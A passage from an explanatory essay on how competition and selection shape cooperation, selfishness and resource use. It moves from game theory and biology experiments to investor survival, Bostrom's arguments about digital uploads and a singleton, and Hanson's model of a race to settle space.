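Selection can also improve growth rate and yield together. Novak and colleagues (2006), in *Experimental Tests for an Evolutionary Trade-Off between Growth Rate and Yield in E. coli*, examined 12 populations that had evolved in the laboratory for 20,000 generations. They found no trade-off in how the populations had changed over time or in how they differed from one another, but they did find one among strains within the same population. A poorly adapted organism may both grow slowly and waste resources, so it can improve in both respects before further gains in one reduce the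 other.

### When the winners ruin their population

A type can win the competition and still leave too little for anyone to live on, including itself. Suppose a pasture can't recover once grazers have cropped it below 10 tonnes, because rain washes away the bare soil. A grazer whose births match its deaths at 20 tonnes of grass could live there indefinitely. One that needs only 5 tonnes to replace its deaths can invade, because at 20 tonnes its births exceed its deaths. Its numbers rise, and it leaves more offspring than its rival at every stage until the grass falls below 10 tonnes and dies out. Both grazers then starve.

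Natural selection cannot prevent overgrazing, because it depends on how well the types present now reproduce relative to one another. It would favour restraint only if the grazers that ate less benefited from doing so, perhaps because each family grazed its own field.

Bacteria have destroyed themselves in the laboratory in a related way, because too few cells cooperated. When *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium, runs out of food, about 100,000 cells gather into a mound. Some become tough spores that can survive until food returns, and most of the others die. Certain mutants make few spores on their own, but when mixed with normal cells they form more than their share of the spores. Biologists call these mutants cheats.

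In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) mixed cheats with normal cells and put them through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. In some mixtures, the cheats became so common that too few normal cells remained to form spores, and the whole population died out. In others, the cheats persisted at high frequency and did little harm, persisted after a severe crash, or disappeared while the normal cells survived.

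The experiment shows that behaviour that benefits individuals can destroy a population, but often doesn't. Where only the cheats died out, they had presumably harmed themselves more than their hosts. Kinship, punishment and reciprocity can also limit cheating, as the next section explains.

### Has life become more powerful?

The fossil record might show whether populations have more often increased their use of resources or collapsed. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argues in *The Evolution of Power* (2023) that competition has made life more powerful over its history, where power is the energy an organism takes up and applies in a given time. On this view, the strongest competitors force others to adapt, and these adaptations open up new resources. In Vermeij's best-known example, crabs, fish and other marine predators became better at breaking shells during the age of the dinosaurs,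 and many snails evolved thicker shells with narrower openings.

In *Escargots through Time*, Finnegan and colleagues (2011) estimated those snails' energy use from the sizes and numbers of fossils and the metabolic rates of living relatives. They concluded that the average snail in warm, shallow seas used about 150% more energy in the Late Cretaceous than in the Late Triassic, more than 100 million years earlier. Most of the increase came from larger bodies. The average then stayed roughly level for the rest of the record, which is hard to reconcile with a continual pressure towards power.

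A rising maximum can also appear without any such pressure. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began near the smallest size and complexity it could have, so it could only spread upward. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum and each takes 100 steps, up or down with equal probability, but never below the minimum. The average lineage ends about eight steps up, and the highest probably ends more than 30 steps up. Half of them are still within about seven steps of the minimum. Someone who recorded only the highest lineage at each point would see steady progress, even though no lineage above the minimum was more likely to rise than to fall.

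Size is easier to measure in fossils than power, and larger animals generally use more energy in total. *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (Heim and colleagues, 2015) compiled the body sizes of more than 17,000 genera from the past 542 million years. Maximum size increased by a factor of more than 100,000, while minimum size decreased by a factor of less than ten. Average size increased 150-fold, more than Gould's argument about chance drift away from a small starting size can explain.

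Selection within each lineage doesn't account for the increase either. Heim and colleagues found that most of it arose because classes of animals that were already large split into more genera than classes of small ones. Many lineages have also evolved to use less energy. Tapeworms have lost their guts because their hosts digest food for them, and cave fish have lost their eyes, which would use energy but be useless in the dark.

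## When selfish behaviour spreads and when it is held back

Competition can make members of a population treat one another worse even if the population's total use of resources does not change. Selection favours whatever raises an individual's fitness relative to others. A hunter who steals his neighbour's meat seems to gain twice, because he eats more and the neighbour eats less. The bolder version of the popular argument is that selfishness must therefore spread.

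The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which this happens. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose these payoffs are numbers of offspring, and a share p of a large population cooperates. When players meet at random, a cooperator can expect 3p offspring and a defector 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p. The difference is 1 + p, so defectors always have more offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows that the share of cooperators falls in every generation. A population that starts with almost all cooperators has an average of about 3 offspring each, and this falls to 1 as defectors take over.

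This result depends on four rules of the game: a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, players meet at random, they never meet again, and groups of players don't compete with each other. Changing any of these rules can stop defectors from taking over.

### Hawks and doves

In the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973, being aggressive towards an aggressive opponent is a mistake. Two animals of the same species want a prize worth V. A "hawk" fights until one side is injured or backs down. A "dove" retreats from a hawk and shares the prize with another dove. An injury costs C, and two hawks are equally likely to win, so each can expect (V − C)/2. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury costs 6, the payoffs are:

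| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −2 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

A single hawk among doves gets 2 from each contest while the doves get 1, so hawks spread. But as they spread, they meet each other more often. If hawks make up a share h of the population, a hawk averages −2h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 4h, and a dove averages 1 − h. These are equal when h is one third. If half the population were hawks, a hawk would average 0 and a dove 0.5, so doves would increase again.

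The population therefore settles at one third hawks, or with every animal fighting a third of the time. Each animal then averages 0.67, whereas in a population of doves each would average 1. Selection has made the animals worse off, as the popular argument implies, but two thirds of them are still doves.

When an injury costs more than the prize is worth, the stable share of hawks is V/C. Aggression therefore limits itself only if fights are costly enough:

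| Cost of injury (prize worth 2) | Share of hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.90 |

In the last row, injuries are so serious that few animals risk them, and the population does almost as well as if it contained only doves.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that rare alternatives can't invade. Any alternative must either do worse against the strategy than the strategy does against itself, or do equally well but do worse against its own kind than the strategy does against the alternative. The definition doesn't require the stable strategy to be good for the population.

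Maynard Smith analysed contests of patience, in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. Both lose time, but only the more patient one wins the prize. In the stable state, how long animals persist varies widely. If the prize is worth 2, each animal loses time worth 1 in the average contest. The winner therefore gains 1 on average and the loser loses 1, so an animal that takes part does no better on average than one that always walks away.

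Yet individual selection can remove this waste. If the first animal to arrive always stays and the second always leaves, neither loses time and the average payoff is 1. Maynard Smith found that such a rule is stable even if the first arrival is no stronger, because a newcomer that breaks the rule faces an opponent prepared to outlast it. Retaliation can have a similar effect in fights. Animals that fight only when attacked share peacefully with each other, while a hawk among them gets into a dangerous fight every time.

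### Helping and harming relatives

Selfish behaviour also spreads less easily if its victims carry the same genes as the individual that benefits. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping others spreads if

rb > c

where c is the fitness the helper gives up, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. For full siblings, r is one half. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more therefore spreads the gene for helping, because half of three is more than one.

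The rule works in reverse for selfishness. Suppose a chick grabs food that raises its own expected number of offspring by 0.1 but lowers a full sibling's by 0.3. The gene for grabbing loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 through the sibling, more than the 0.1 it gains, so selection opposes it. If the victim were unrelated, the same behaviour would spread.

Relatedness in this sense need not come from a shared family. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that r can be positive whenever carriers of a gene tend to help other carriers, for example because the gene also gives them a visible sign that they recognise in each other.

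Few researchers have tested the whole rule in birds or mammals that help to raise others' young. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) did so with a long-term study in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, and found that helping reduced a bird's own chances of survival. Relatedness and the benefit to others had to outweigh this cost.

Theorists still disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) reports a consensus that the rule works when the effects of behaviour on fitness add up. If two helpers together achieve more than twice as much as one, for instance, a more complicated rule describes the outcome better. b and c can be defined so that the simple rule always holds, but van Veelen argues that it may then no longer describe the effects of the behaviour.

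### Selection at two levels

Cooperators can lose ground within every group and still become more common overall. The Price equation, which Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, uses to analyse such cases, splits the change into two parts:

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

*The Price equation program* (2018) explains how to apply the Price equation to groups. Here p is the share of cooperators in a group, w is the group's average fitness, and a bar means the average over all groups. The first part measures the extent to which groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The second measures how the share of cooperators changes within groups, giving more weight to groups that leave more offspring.

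In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. Each individual's fitness is 1 plus the proportion of cooperators in its group, minus 0.1 if it cooperates.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.7 | 1.1 | |
| Fitness of a defector | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
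| Cooperators among the offspring | 136 of 172 | 22 of 118 | 158 of 290 |
| Share of cooperators | 80% → 79% | 20% → 19% | 50% → 54% |

Defectors do better in both groups, but the group with more cooperators produces more offspring. In the Price equation, the difference between groups contributes 0.081 and the changes within them contribute −0.016. Dividing their sum, 0.065, by the average fitness of 1.45 gives the overall rise of about 4.5 percentage points. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes the same effect in a model of microbes and identifies it as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data.

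The rise in the cooperators' share lasts only if the groups keep differing. If the offspring mix and form new groups that each contain 54% cooperators, no group has an advantage, and the cooperators' share falls to 53% in the next generation. If the two groups never mix and can grow without limit, cooperators reach about 69% of the total after seven generations, because the group with more cooperators soon contains nearly everyone. But defectors continue to gain within that group, and cooperators are a minority again after 23 generations.

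Groups must also be free to grow at different rates. If each territory had room for only 100 offspring, the cooperative group's higher fertility would give it no advantage, and the overall share of cooperators would fall to 49%. Frank points out that limited space can remove selection between groups in this way, and that selfish behaviour also prevails if there are many generations of competition within groups for each round of competition between them.

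This calculation is closely related to Hamilton's rule. Frank measures relatedness, r, as the share of all variation that lies between groups. In the example, the variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so r = 0.36. A cooperator gives up 0.1 and brings the group a total benefit of 1. Since 0.36 × 1 is more than 0.1, cooperators increase overall. If the groups had started with 65 and 35 cooperators, r would have been 0.09 and cooperators would have declined overall.

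Frank also uses relatedness to predict how fiercely individuals should compete. In this model, an individual that puts a share z of its effort into competing with its neighbours has fitness

w = (z/z_g)(1 − z_g)

where z_g is the group's average. The first factor is the individual's share of what the group produces, and the second is the amount produced, which shrinks as competition intensifies. These pressures balance at z = 1 − r. With r = 0.36, individuals spend 64% of their effort on competing. If they were unrelated they would approach 100%, and the group would produce almost nothing. If group output depended only a tenth as strongly on how its members behaved, they would spend 95% even with r = 0.36.

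Some natural process must therefore keep sorting cooperators and defectors into different groups. The spread of defectors sometimes causes this sorting. In the simulations in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, the population shrank as defectors spread. The makeup of the smaller groups then varied more by chance, and some contained only cooperators. Those groups grew and restored the population until defectors invaded again.

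*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* studies a more extreme kind of help, using engineered *E. coli* cells that die in the presence of an antibiotic and release an enzyme that breaks it down. A cell that dies can't benefit from the enzyme it releases, but in the paper's model this behaviour can still evolve if the population is split strongly enough into separate groups.

### Selecting hens by the cage

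According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, selection between groups is most effective when the groups are small and made up of close relatives, few individuals move between them, and groups that fail disappear completely. A poultry breeder can create these conditions, but the paper adds that most biologists think they are too rare to explain much cooperation in nature.

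Hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes fatally, and breeding from the best individuals can make this worse. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) explain in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* that a hen with good genes for her own survival may also be more aggressive. Suppose a hen's genes add 10 days to her own life but take 2 days from each of her 11 cage mates. She looks like one of the best birds to breed from, but her genes reduce the cage's combined lifespan by 12 days. In a flour beetle experiment that Ellen and colleagues cite, selecting individuals to increase population size made the populations smaller.

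Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead kept or rejected whole cages of hens, each cage holding the offspring of one father. The breeding programme began with White Leghorns in 1982. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, compared with 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone, with no cage mates to attack them. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days. The number of eggs per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237, mostly because hens lived longer, but they also laid more per day.

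*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compared the birds' behaviour after seven generations of selection by cage. In cages of 12 with intact beaks, the selected hens had fewer aggressive encounters than the unselected line they came from, and both had fewer than a commercial strain. But in staged contests between pairs, selected hens were no less aggressive than unselected ones, and selected males were more aggressive.

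The unselected hens in Muir's comparison lived in single cages, so better conditions in later years could explain part of the fall in mortality among the caged groups. Craig and Muir's results are useful here because all their hens lived in the same kinds of cage. The hens caged together were also relatives, which Ellen and colleagues consider necessary for this method to work well. The experiment therefore supports Hamilton's rule as much as it supports selection between groups, and it shows how quickly selfish behaviour can decline when a breeder accepts or rejects each family as a whole.

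### Meeting the same partner again

Unrelated individuals can also restrain each other if they meet repeatedly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can use "tit for tat", cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, a pair plays ten rounds on average.

| | Total against tit for tat | Total against a constant defector |
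|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat gets | 30 | 9 |
| A constant defector gets | 14 | 10 |

A defector wins the first round against tit for tat but then gets only 1 point per round. Once more than about 6% of the population plays tit for tat, those players do better on average than constant defectors, because they do well with each other. Below that level, they meet each other too rarely to come out ahead.

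Reciprocity of this kind works only if players are likely enough to meet again. With these payoffs, always defecting is the better response to tit for tat unless the chance of another round is above one half. Reciprocity also requires players to make few mistakes. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that a single accidental defection can set off a series of retaliations between two players who would otherwise cooperate. Some strategies forgive more easily, but Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every setting.

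### Extortion wins matches but loses populations

Repetition also creates opportunities for exploitation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that never score less than their opponent in the long run. They call a player who uses such a strategy an extortioner. The extortioner scores more than the opponent unless both end up always defecting.

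An extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. It fixes a ratio between the two players' gains above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. To get three times its opponent's gain, for example, it can cooperate with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
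| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The extortioner's opponent scores highest by always cooperating. The opponent then averages about 1.91 per round and the extortioner 3.73, so their gains above 1 are 0.91 and 2.73. If the opponent resists by defecting, both do worse. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that kept making small changes to increase its own score. It ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner the highest score it could get.

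Extortioners do badly against each other, which limits how far selection favours exploitation. When two of them meet, they get stuck in mutual defection and average 1. In a population of unconditional cooperators, who average 3 together, extortioners would spread at first because they average 3.73 against a cooperator. Once extortioners were common, cooperators would do better, because a cooperator gets 1.91 against an extortioner and another extortioner gets only 1. As with hawks, extortioners have fewer opponents to exploit as they spread, and the mixture settles at about 44% extortioners.

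They do worse still against opponents who cooperate conditionally. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) illustrates this with a related strategy, which fixes its opponent's score at 2 instead of demanding a multiple of it. Its opponent was "Pavlov", which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The coercive strategy won every match, by 2.455 to 2. But Pavlov players average 3 with each other, while coercive players hold each other to 2. Pavlov therefore had the higher average in every mixture of the two, and the coercive players died out. Simulations with 1,024 players gave the same result.

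Coercive players could avoid this by recognising and cooperating with each other. Adami and Hintze calculated that coercive players would then drive out constant defectors after reaching 20% of the population. If their opponents also learned to recognise and cooperate with their own kind, coercive players would need to make up more than 69% of the population. Opponents could also evolve to imitate the sign that coercive players use to recognise each other.

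Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favours "generous" strategies, which are almost the opposite of extortion. These strategies cooperate fully with cooperators and punish defectors only mildly, so they never outscore an opponent. In simulated populations of 100 that started with extortioners, generous strategies took over. In simulations that allowed every strategy based on only the previous round, larger populations spent over 100 times longer near the most durable generous strategies than expected by chance.

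However, defectors can spread in a large population if players are too generous. To prevent this, when a generous player scores 1 point less than it would under mutual cooperation, the opponent who caused the loss must also lose more than about half a point.

Extortion succeeds in very small populations, where a player can raise its relative fitness by harming a rival. If there are only two players, all that matters is beating the other, even if both do badly. In a population of 1,000, lowering one opponent's score hardly affects the average, so a player does better by earning more itself. Similarly, the hunter who steals from his neighbour in a large clan gains from the extra meat, but the neighbour's hunger does little to raise the hunter's relative fitness.

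Extortioners also do better if they never meet each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that their prospects improve significantly when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes inside it. A host could then exploit its microbes without its descendants playing against other hosts.

### Reputation and punishment

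Even strangers who meet only once may cooperate if news travels. Suppose help costs the giver c and is worth b to the recipient, and people refuse to help anyone they know to be selfish. In a population of helpers, each gets b and pays c. A selfish person pays nothing but gets help only from those who haven't heard, so if a share q know, this person gets (1 − q)b. Helping is the better policy if

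qb > c

If helping takes one unit from the helper and gives four to the recipient, reputation restrains selfishness only if more than a quarter of the people someone meets know how that person has behaved. A selfish person can escape this restraint by moving to a new town or paying for a false reputation.

Punishment deters cheating if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. A thief who gains 2 and has an even chance of being caught loses on average only if the penalty is more than 4. But punishers often lose something by punishing, while people who cooperate and never punish still benefit from their efforts. Punishers therefore need some way to make up the loss, such as protecting their relatives or earning a useful reputation. The loss is also smaller when cheats are rare. If a punisher loses 1 for each cheat punished, the average loss per meeting is 0.01 when one person in 100 cheats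 and 0.5 when half do. The threat of punishment can therefore maintain honesty in a mostly honest population more easily than it can establish honesty where cheating is common.

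## Saving, copying and space settlement over the long run

Breeding is only one way for a type to become more common. Family fortunes also meet Lewontin's three conditions if each generation of owners keeps the same habits, because fortunes grow faster when their owners reinvest more of the return.

Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. One reinvests the whole return, while the other spends a fifth of it, so his fortune grows by 4% a year.

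| Years | Spender's share of the joint wealth | Spender's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 28% | 50 times |
| 200 | 13% | 2,550 times |
| 500 | 0.8% | 330 million times |

This is the two-type formula again, with yearly growth in place of offspring. The ratio of the spender's fortune to the saver's after t years is (1.04/1.05)ᵗ. Nobody takes anything from the spender, and he gets richer every year, but he ends up with less than 1% of the total.

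No real fortune grows for so long. The saver's fortune would have to multiply about 39 billion times, and taxes, wars or extravagant heirs would stop its growth long before that. But the shares depend almost entirely on the gap between the growth rates, so they would be much the same if both returns were lower by the same amount.

The owner who consumes less ends up richer. A contented man who lives on bread and leaves his money in the bank accumulates wealth faster than a restless one who keeps replacing his yacht, so a constant wish for more can be a handicap.

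### Which investors survive

In economics, the market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets weed out poor investors. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Armen Alchian's 1950 statement of it, that those who make profits survive, whatever their reasoning or motives.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, worked out which investors last. Their traders differ in patience, in beliefs and in how their satisfaction rises with consumption, which also determines their attitude to risk. A discount factor β, a number below 1, measures patience. It is the value a trader puts on satisfaction next period compared with the same satisfaction now. Traders can bet on every possible event, which economists call a complete market. Each trader then has a survival index

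s = ln β − Σ ρ ln(ρ/ρ′)

where ρ is the true probability of an event, ρ′ is the probability the trader believes, and the sum covers all events. The sum is zero for a trader with accurate beliefs and larger for one with worse beliefs. Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose index is below the highest one ends up consuming next to nothing.

Here is how three invented traders would fare if they bet on a fair coin:

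| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 |
| 0.98 | 60% | −0.041 |
| 0.99 | 70% | −0.097 |

The trader who believes heads has a 60% chance wins because his patience makes up for his error, and market prices then settle at 60%.

The process is easiest to follow if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. A trader with discount factor β then consumes a share 1 − β of his wealth each period and bets the rest in proportion to his beliefs. Compared with someone who bets evenly, a trader who puts 60% on heads multiplies his relative wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails, so one of each leaves him 4% behind. Over the same two tosses, a trader with a discount factor of 0.98 ends up about 6% ahead of one who places the same bets but has a discount factor of 0.95. The economist Thomas Norman shows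 that in this logarithmic case traders' shares of consumption can follow the replicator dynamics, the standard equations for competing types in evolutionary game theory.

In an earlier paper (1992), Blume and Easley gave all investors the same saving rate. The investor whose wealth had the highest average logarithmic growth then won, and this is often not the one who aims for the highest expected wealth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and every pound bet on the correct side pays back two. Someone who always bets everything on heads has the highest expected wealth, but he loses it all on the first tails, and only 0.6% of such gamblers survive ten tosses. Someone who always bets 60% of his wealth on heads and 40% on tails never goes broke, and over the long run his wealth grows by about 2% per toss.

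In these models, patience and accurate beliefs matter more than appetite. A craving to consume now is a form of impatience, which lowers the survival index. But every trader in the models always wants to consume more, so the results cover only differences in the strength of appetite and don't show how a contented trader would fare.

The results also have limits. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that how people's satisfaction changes with consumption can affect their survival in incomplete markets, where traders can't insure against everything. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) finds that less rational traders can also survive, depending on how different types of trader affect each other and on the trading frictions each type faces.

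In a growing economy, people who are hard to satisfy may have an advantage after all. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, found that the trader who is effectively less averse to risk survives in such an economy. This is probably because that trader's interest in extra consumption fades more slowly. When consumption doubles, an extra pound may be worth half as much to one person and a quarter as much to another. The second person has less reason to save for a richer future.

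### Copies without childhoods

Rich people have seldom used their money to have as many descendants as possible. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that this restraint is an evolutionary "disequilibrium", a mismatch between inherited desires and modern conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could, but few men do. Bostrom expects that if technology stood still, a direct desire for many children, an aversion to birth control, or a culture that encourages large families would eventually spread. Hutterite women, whose religious community opposes birth control, average nine children.

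Digital minds could end the mismatch much faster. Bostrom imagines "uploads", minds that run on computers and are made from detailed scans of human brains. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would start as an adult, so the population could double within days. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, so unrestricted copying would push incomes down until most uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves.

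Settling space would not prevent this for long. Over a century, a settled sphere with a radius of 100 light-years, expanding at the speed of light, would grow to eight times its original volume, while a population that doubled every year would multiply by more than 10³⁰.

Bostrom describes two ways competition among such minds could go wrong even as technology advanced. In the first, uploads might outsource arithmetic to specialised programs, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals would overtake those that preferred to do everything themselves. If the most efficient combinations of programs were not conscious, society could become enormously rich with nobody to benefit. In the second, workers might remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks, because love, games and music no longer helped them compete.

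Art and humour might survive as ways to show off, as the peacock's tail has, but Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Some displays also have no value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth in public.

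The argument holds only if enjoyment makes workers less productive. People in a mildly good mood seem to explore and plan more, but designed minds might not need moods for this. Bostrom sees no strong reason to assume that competition will eliminate enjoyment, or that it won't. He rejects only the confident belief that evolution will keep producing things we value.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

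Bostrom calls agents that value enjoyment, friendship and hobbies for their own sake "eudaemonic agents", and contrasts them with agents that maximise their own fitness. The maximisers could win by taking everything the eudaemonic agents own, or by claiming nearly all new resources while the eudaemonic agents remain as numerous as ever. The spender in the table loses in the second way, growing richer while his share shrinks. Bostrom considers even that a disaster, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to something else.

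Stopping fitness-maximisers from appearing would be difficult. Computers can check copies for random errors, but an upload might also change through learning, persuasion or new mental abilities. And some people alive today would probably copy themselves as often as they could.

Bostrom therefore prefers to change which traits make an agent fit. A government could tax fitness-maximisers and subsidise eudaemonic agents. In the example of the two fortunes, a yearly tax of about 0.95% on the saver's wealth would cut his growth to 4%, and each fortune's share of the total would stop changing.

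He gives three reasons why a free market might not protect eudaemonic agents without such a policy. More productive agents might steal from them or influence laws in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents might also lose their values, or have offspring who don't share them. Finally, many people might want such agents to exist in the far future, but each might leave others to pay for them.

A country that imposed the tax alone and spent the revenue on enjoyment would grow at 4% while its rivals grew at 5%, so it would end up like the spender. It might foresee this and drop the policy before it fell behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level that can set the terms of competition. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance, a superintelligent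 machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces.

Bostrom admits that eudaemonic agents might also survive an open struggle. Some could join the winning alliance early and get a permanent guarantee of safety, if advanced minds can prove they will keep their promises. But the survivors would in effect have formed a singleton, after a war that a peaceful agreement could have avoided. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

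### A race between the stars

Even a singleton would struggle to control settlers who are already light-years away. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what competition would do to them. He assumed that:

- nothing travels faster than light, and technology no longer improves;
- useful resources lie in "oases" such as stars, with almost empty space between them;
- colonies act independently and differ in their values;
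- nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so each belongs to whoever lands first.

A settlement begins when a "seed", a craft able to found a colony, lands at an oasis. The colony grows and then launches more seeds towards oases further out, although many fail on the way. If R is the colony's resources after it has built a launcher, C is what each seed costs, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight, then the number that survive is

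G = R / (C × A)

At the front of the wave, nearly every oasis is empty, so a surviving seed will almost certainly find one to settle. The lineage's average speed is the distance of each flight divided by the time between landings, including the time the colony spends growing.

Suppose ten seeds from each colony survive on average. A rival colony could launch only a tenth as many seeds, and one would still survive on average. If a colony's launching capacity doubles every five years, the rival could launch about 17 years earlier and pull ahead. Others could then overtake the rival by giving up any remaining surplus of surviving seeds to go faster. This continues until going any faster would make a lineage die out, so at the front only one seed from each colony survives on average.

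A lineage that delays expansion for small luxuries falls behind the frontier. Suppose each colony grows for 30 years and then sends seeds ten light-years at half the speed of light. Each step takes 50 years, so the lineage advances at 20% of the speed of light. If every colony in another lineage spends five extra years enjoying itself before sending seeds, that lineage advances at about 18%. When the first lineage reaches 10,000 light-years, the second is about 900 light-years behind, among stars that other settlers have already claimed.

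The race also favours tougher seeds. If the danger per light-year is constant and one ordinary seed in a trillion would survive a flight, then one in a million seeds that can withstand twice as much danger would survive it. Doubling their toughness again raises this to one in a thousand.

Settlers who fall behind face more competition for fewer oases. If they still hold the values of their ancestors, who were at the front, they use whatever they find to try to catch up. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

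The assumption about property rights is crucial. If settlers respected reserved stars, a lineage could expand slowly and still have stars to settle. Hanson thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also acknowledged that he had not properly modelled coordination between colonies, or slower waves of settlers with different values.

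In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson restated the model for general readers. He gave at least a 5% chance that its assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. The analysis applies only if personalities vary, persist across generations and compete for enough generations, much like Lewontin's conditions. Hanson expects life at the front to be as hard as that of most wild animals, though he thinks the settlers could still be happy.

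A strong government near Earth could prevent the race while its economy and technology were still advancing quickly, because richer and better-equipped forces could overtake any early deserters. Once that growth slowed and enough different settlers had left at high speed, the government could no longer stop the race.

The restatement also weakens the conclusion for most of settled space. A lineage can keep up with the front while devoting a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stay behind. Those colonists can remain where they are because conquering a settled oasis takes more resources than it yields. The race selects only weakly against leaving them behind, and Hanson says their way of life could be almost arbitrary. Most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the front, so the harshest competition would directly shape only a small part of it.

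### Do grasping values win?

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* extends Hanson's idea from settlers to values in general. According to the essay, some values encourage expansion more than others, so we should expect the most powerful civilisations to hold the more expansionist ones. A civilisation that values expansion for its own sake will probably claim more territory than one that objects to polluting space.

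According to the essay, competition within a civilisation will probably change values more than competition between civilisations, unless something fixes those values early. The essay calls the basic thesis trivially true but leaves open how strong the effect is. One reader commented that the speed of light could make the effect weak, because if near-light travel takes few resources, mildly expansionist civilisations will spread almost as fast as fanatical ones.

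The researcher Carl Shulman had made a stronger objection in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread. The Eudaimonians could spread almost as fast as the Locusts if they postponed creating happy lives until they had claimed their territory.

A probe that builds copies of itself needs a huge store of software, star maps and technical knowledge anyway. Shulman suggested that instructions for creating happy lives later might add a billionth to that store and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, much less than bad luck could delay them. The pleasure-loving settlers in the earlier example lost ground because they paused at every star.

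Even a difference of a trillionth would matter if the race went on forever, but competition can act over only a few billion light-years, because the expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies out of reach. The Eudaimonians also wouldn't have to burn everything they found. As the reachable universe filled up, they would gain less and less from extra speed, and they could save the last regions for happy lives.

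Shulman also argued that probes would mutate far less than living things. A computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any that differ, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. Bostrom agrees that random copying errors would be rare, but his worry about learning still applies, because a probe clever enough to build an industry around an unfamiliar star might also revise its goals.

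There may not be enough generations for selection to have much effect either. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that Hanson's settlers make many short hops, whereas an advanced civilisation could send probes directly to every reachable galaxy and then spread to the stars inside each one. A small advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread. In two generations, a 1% advantage raises a type's ratio to its rival by only 2%.

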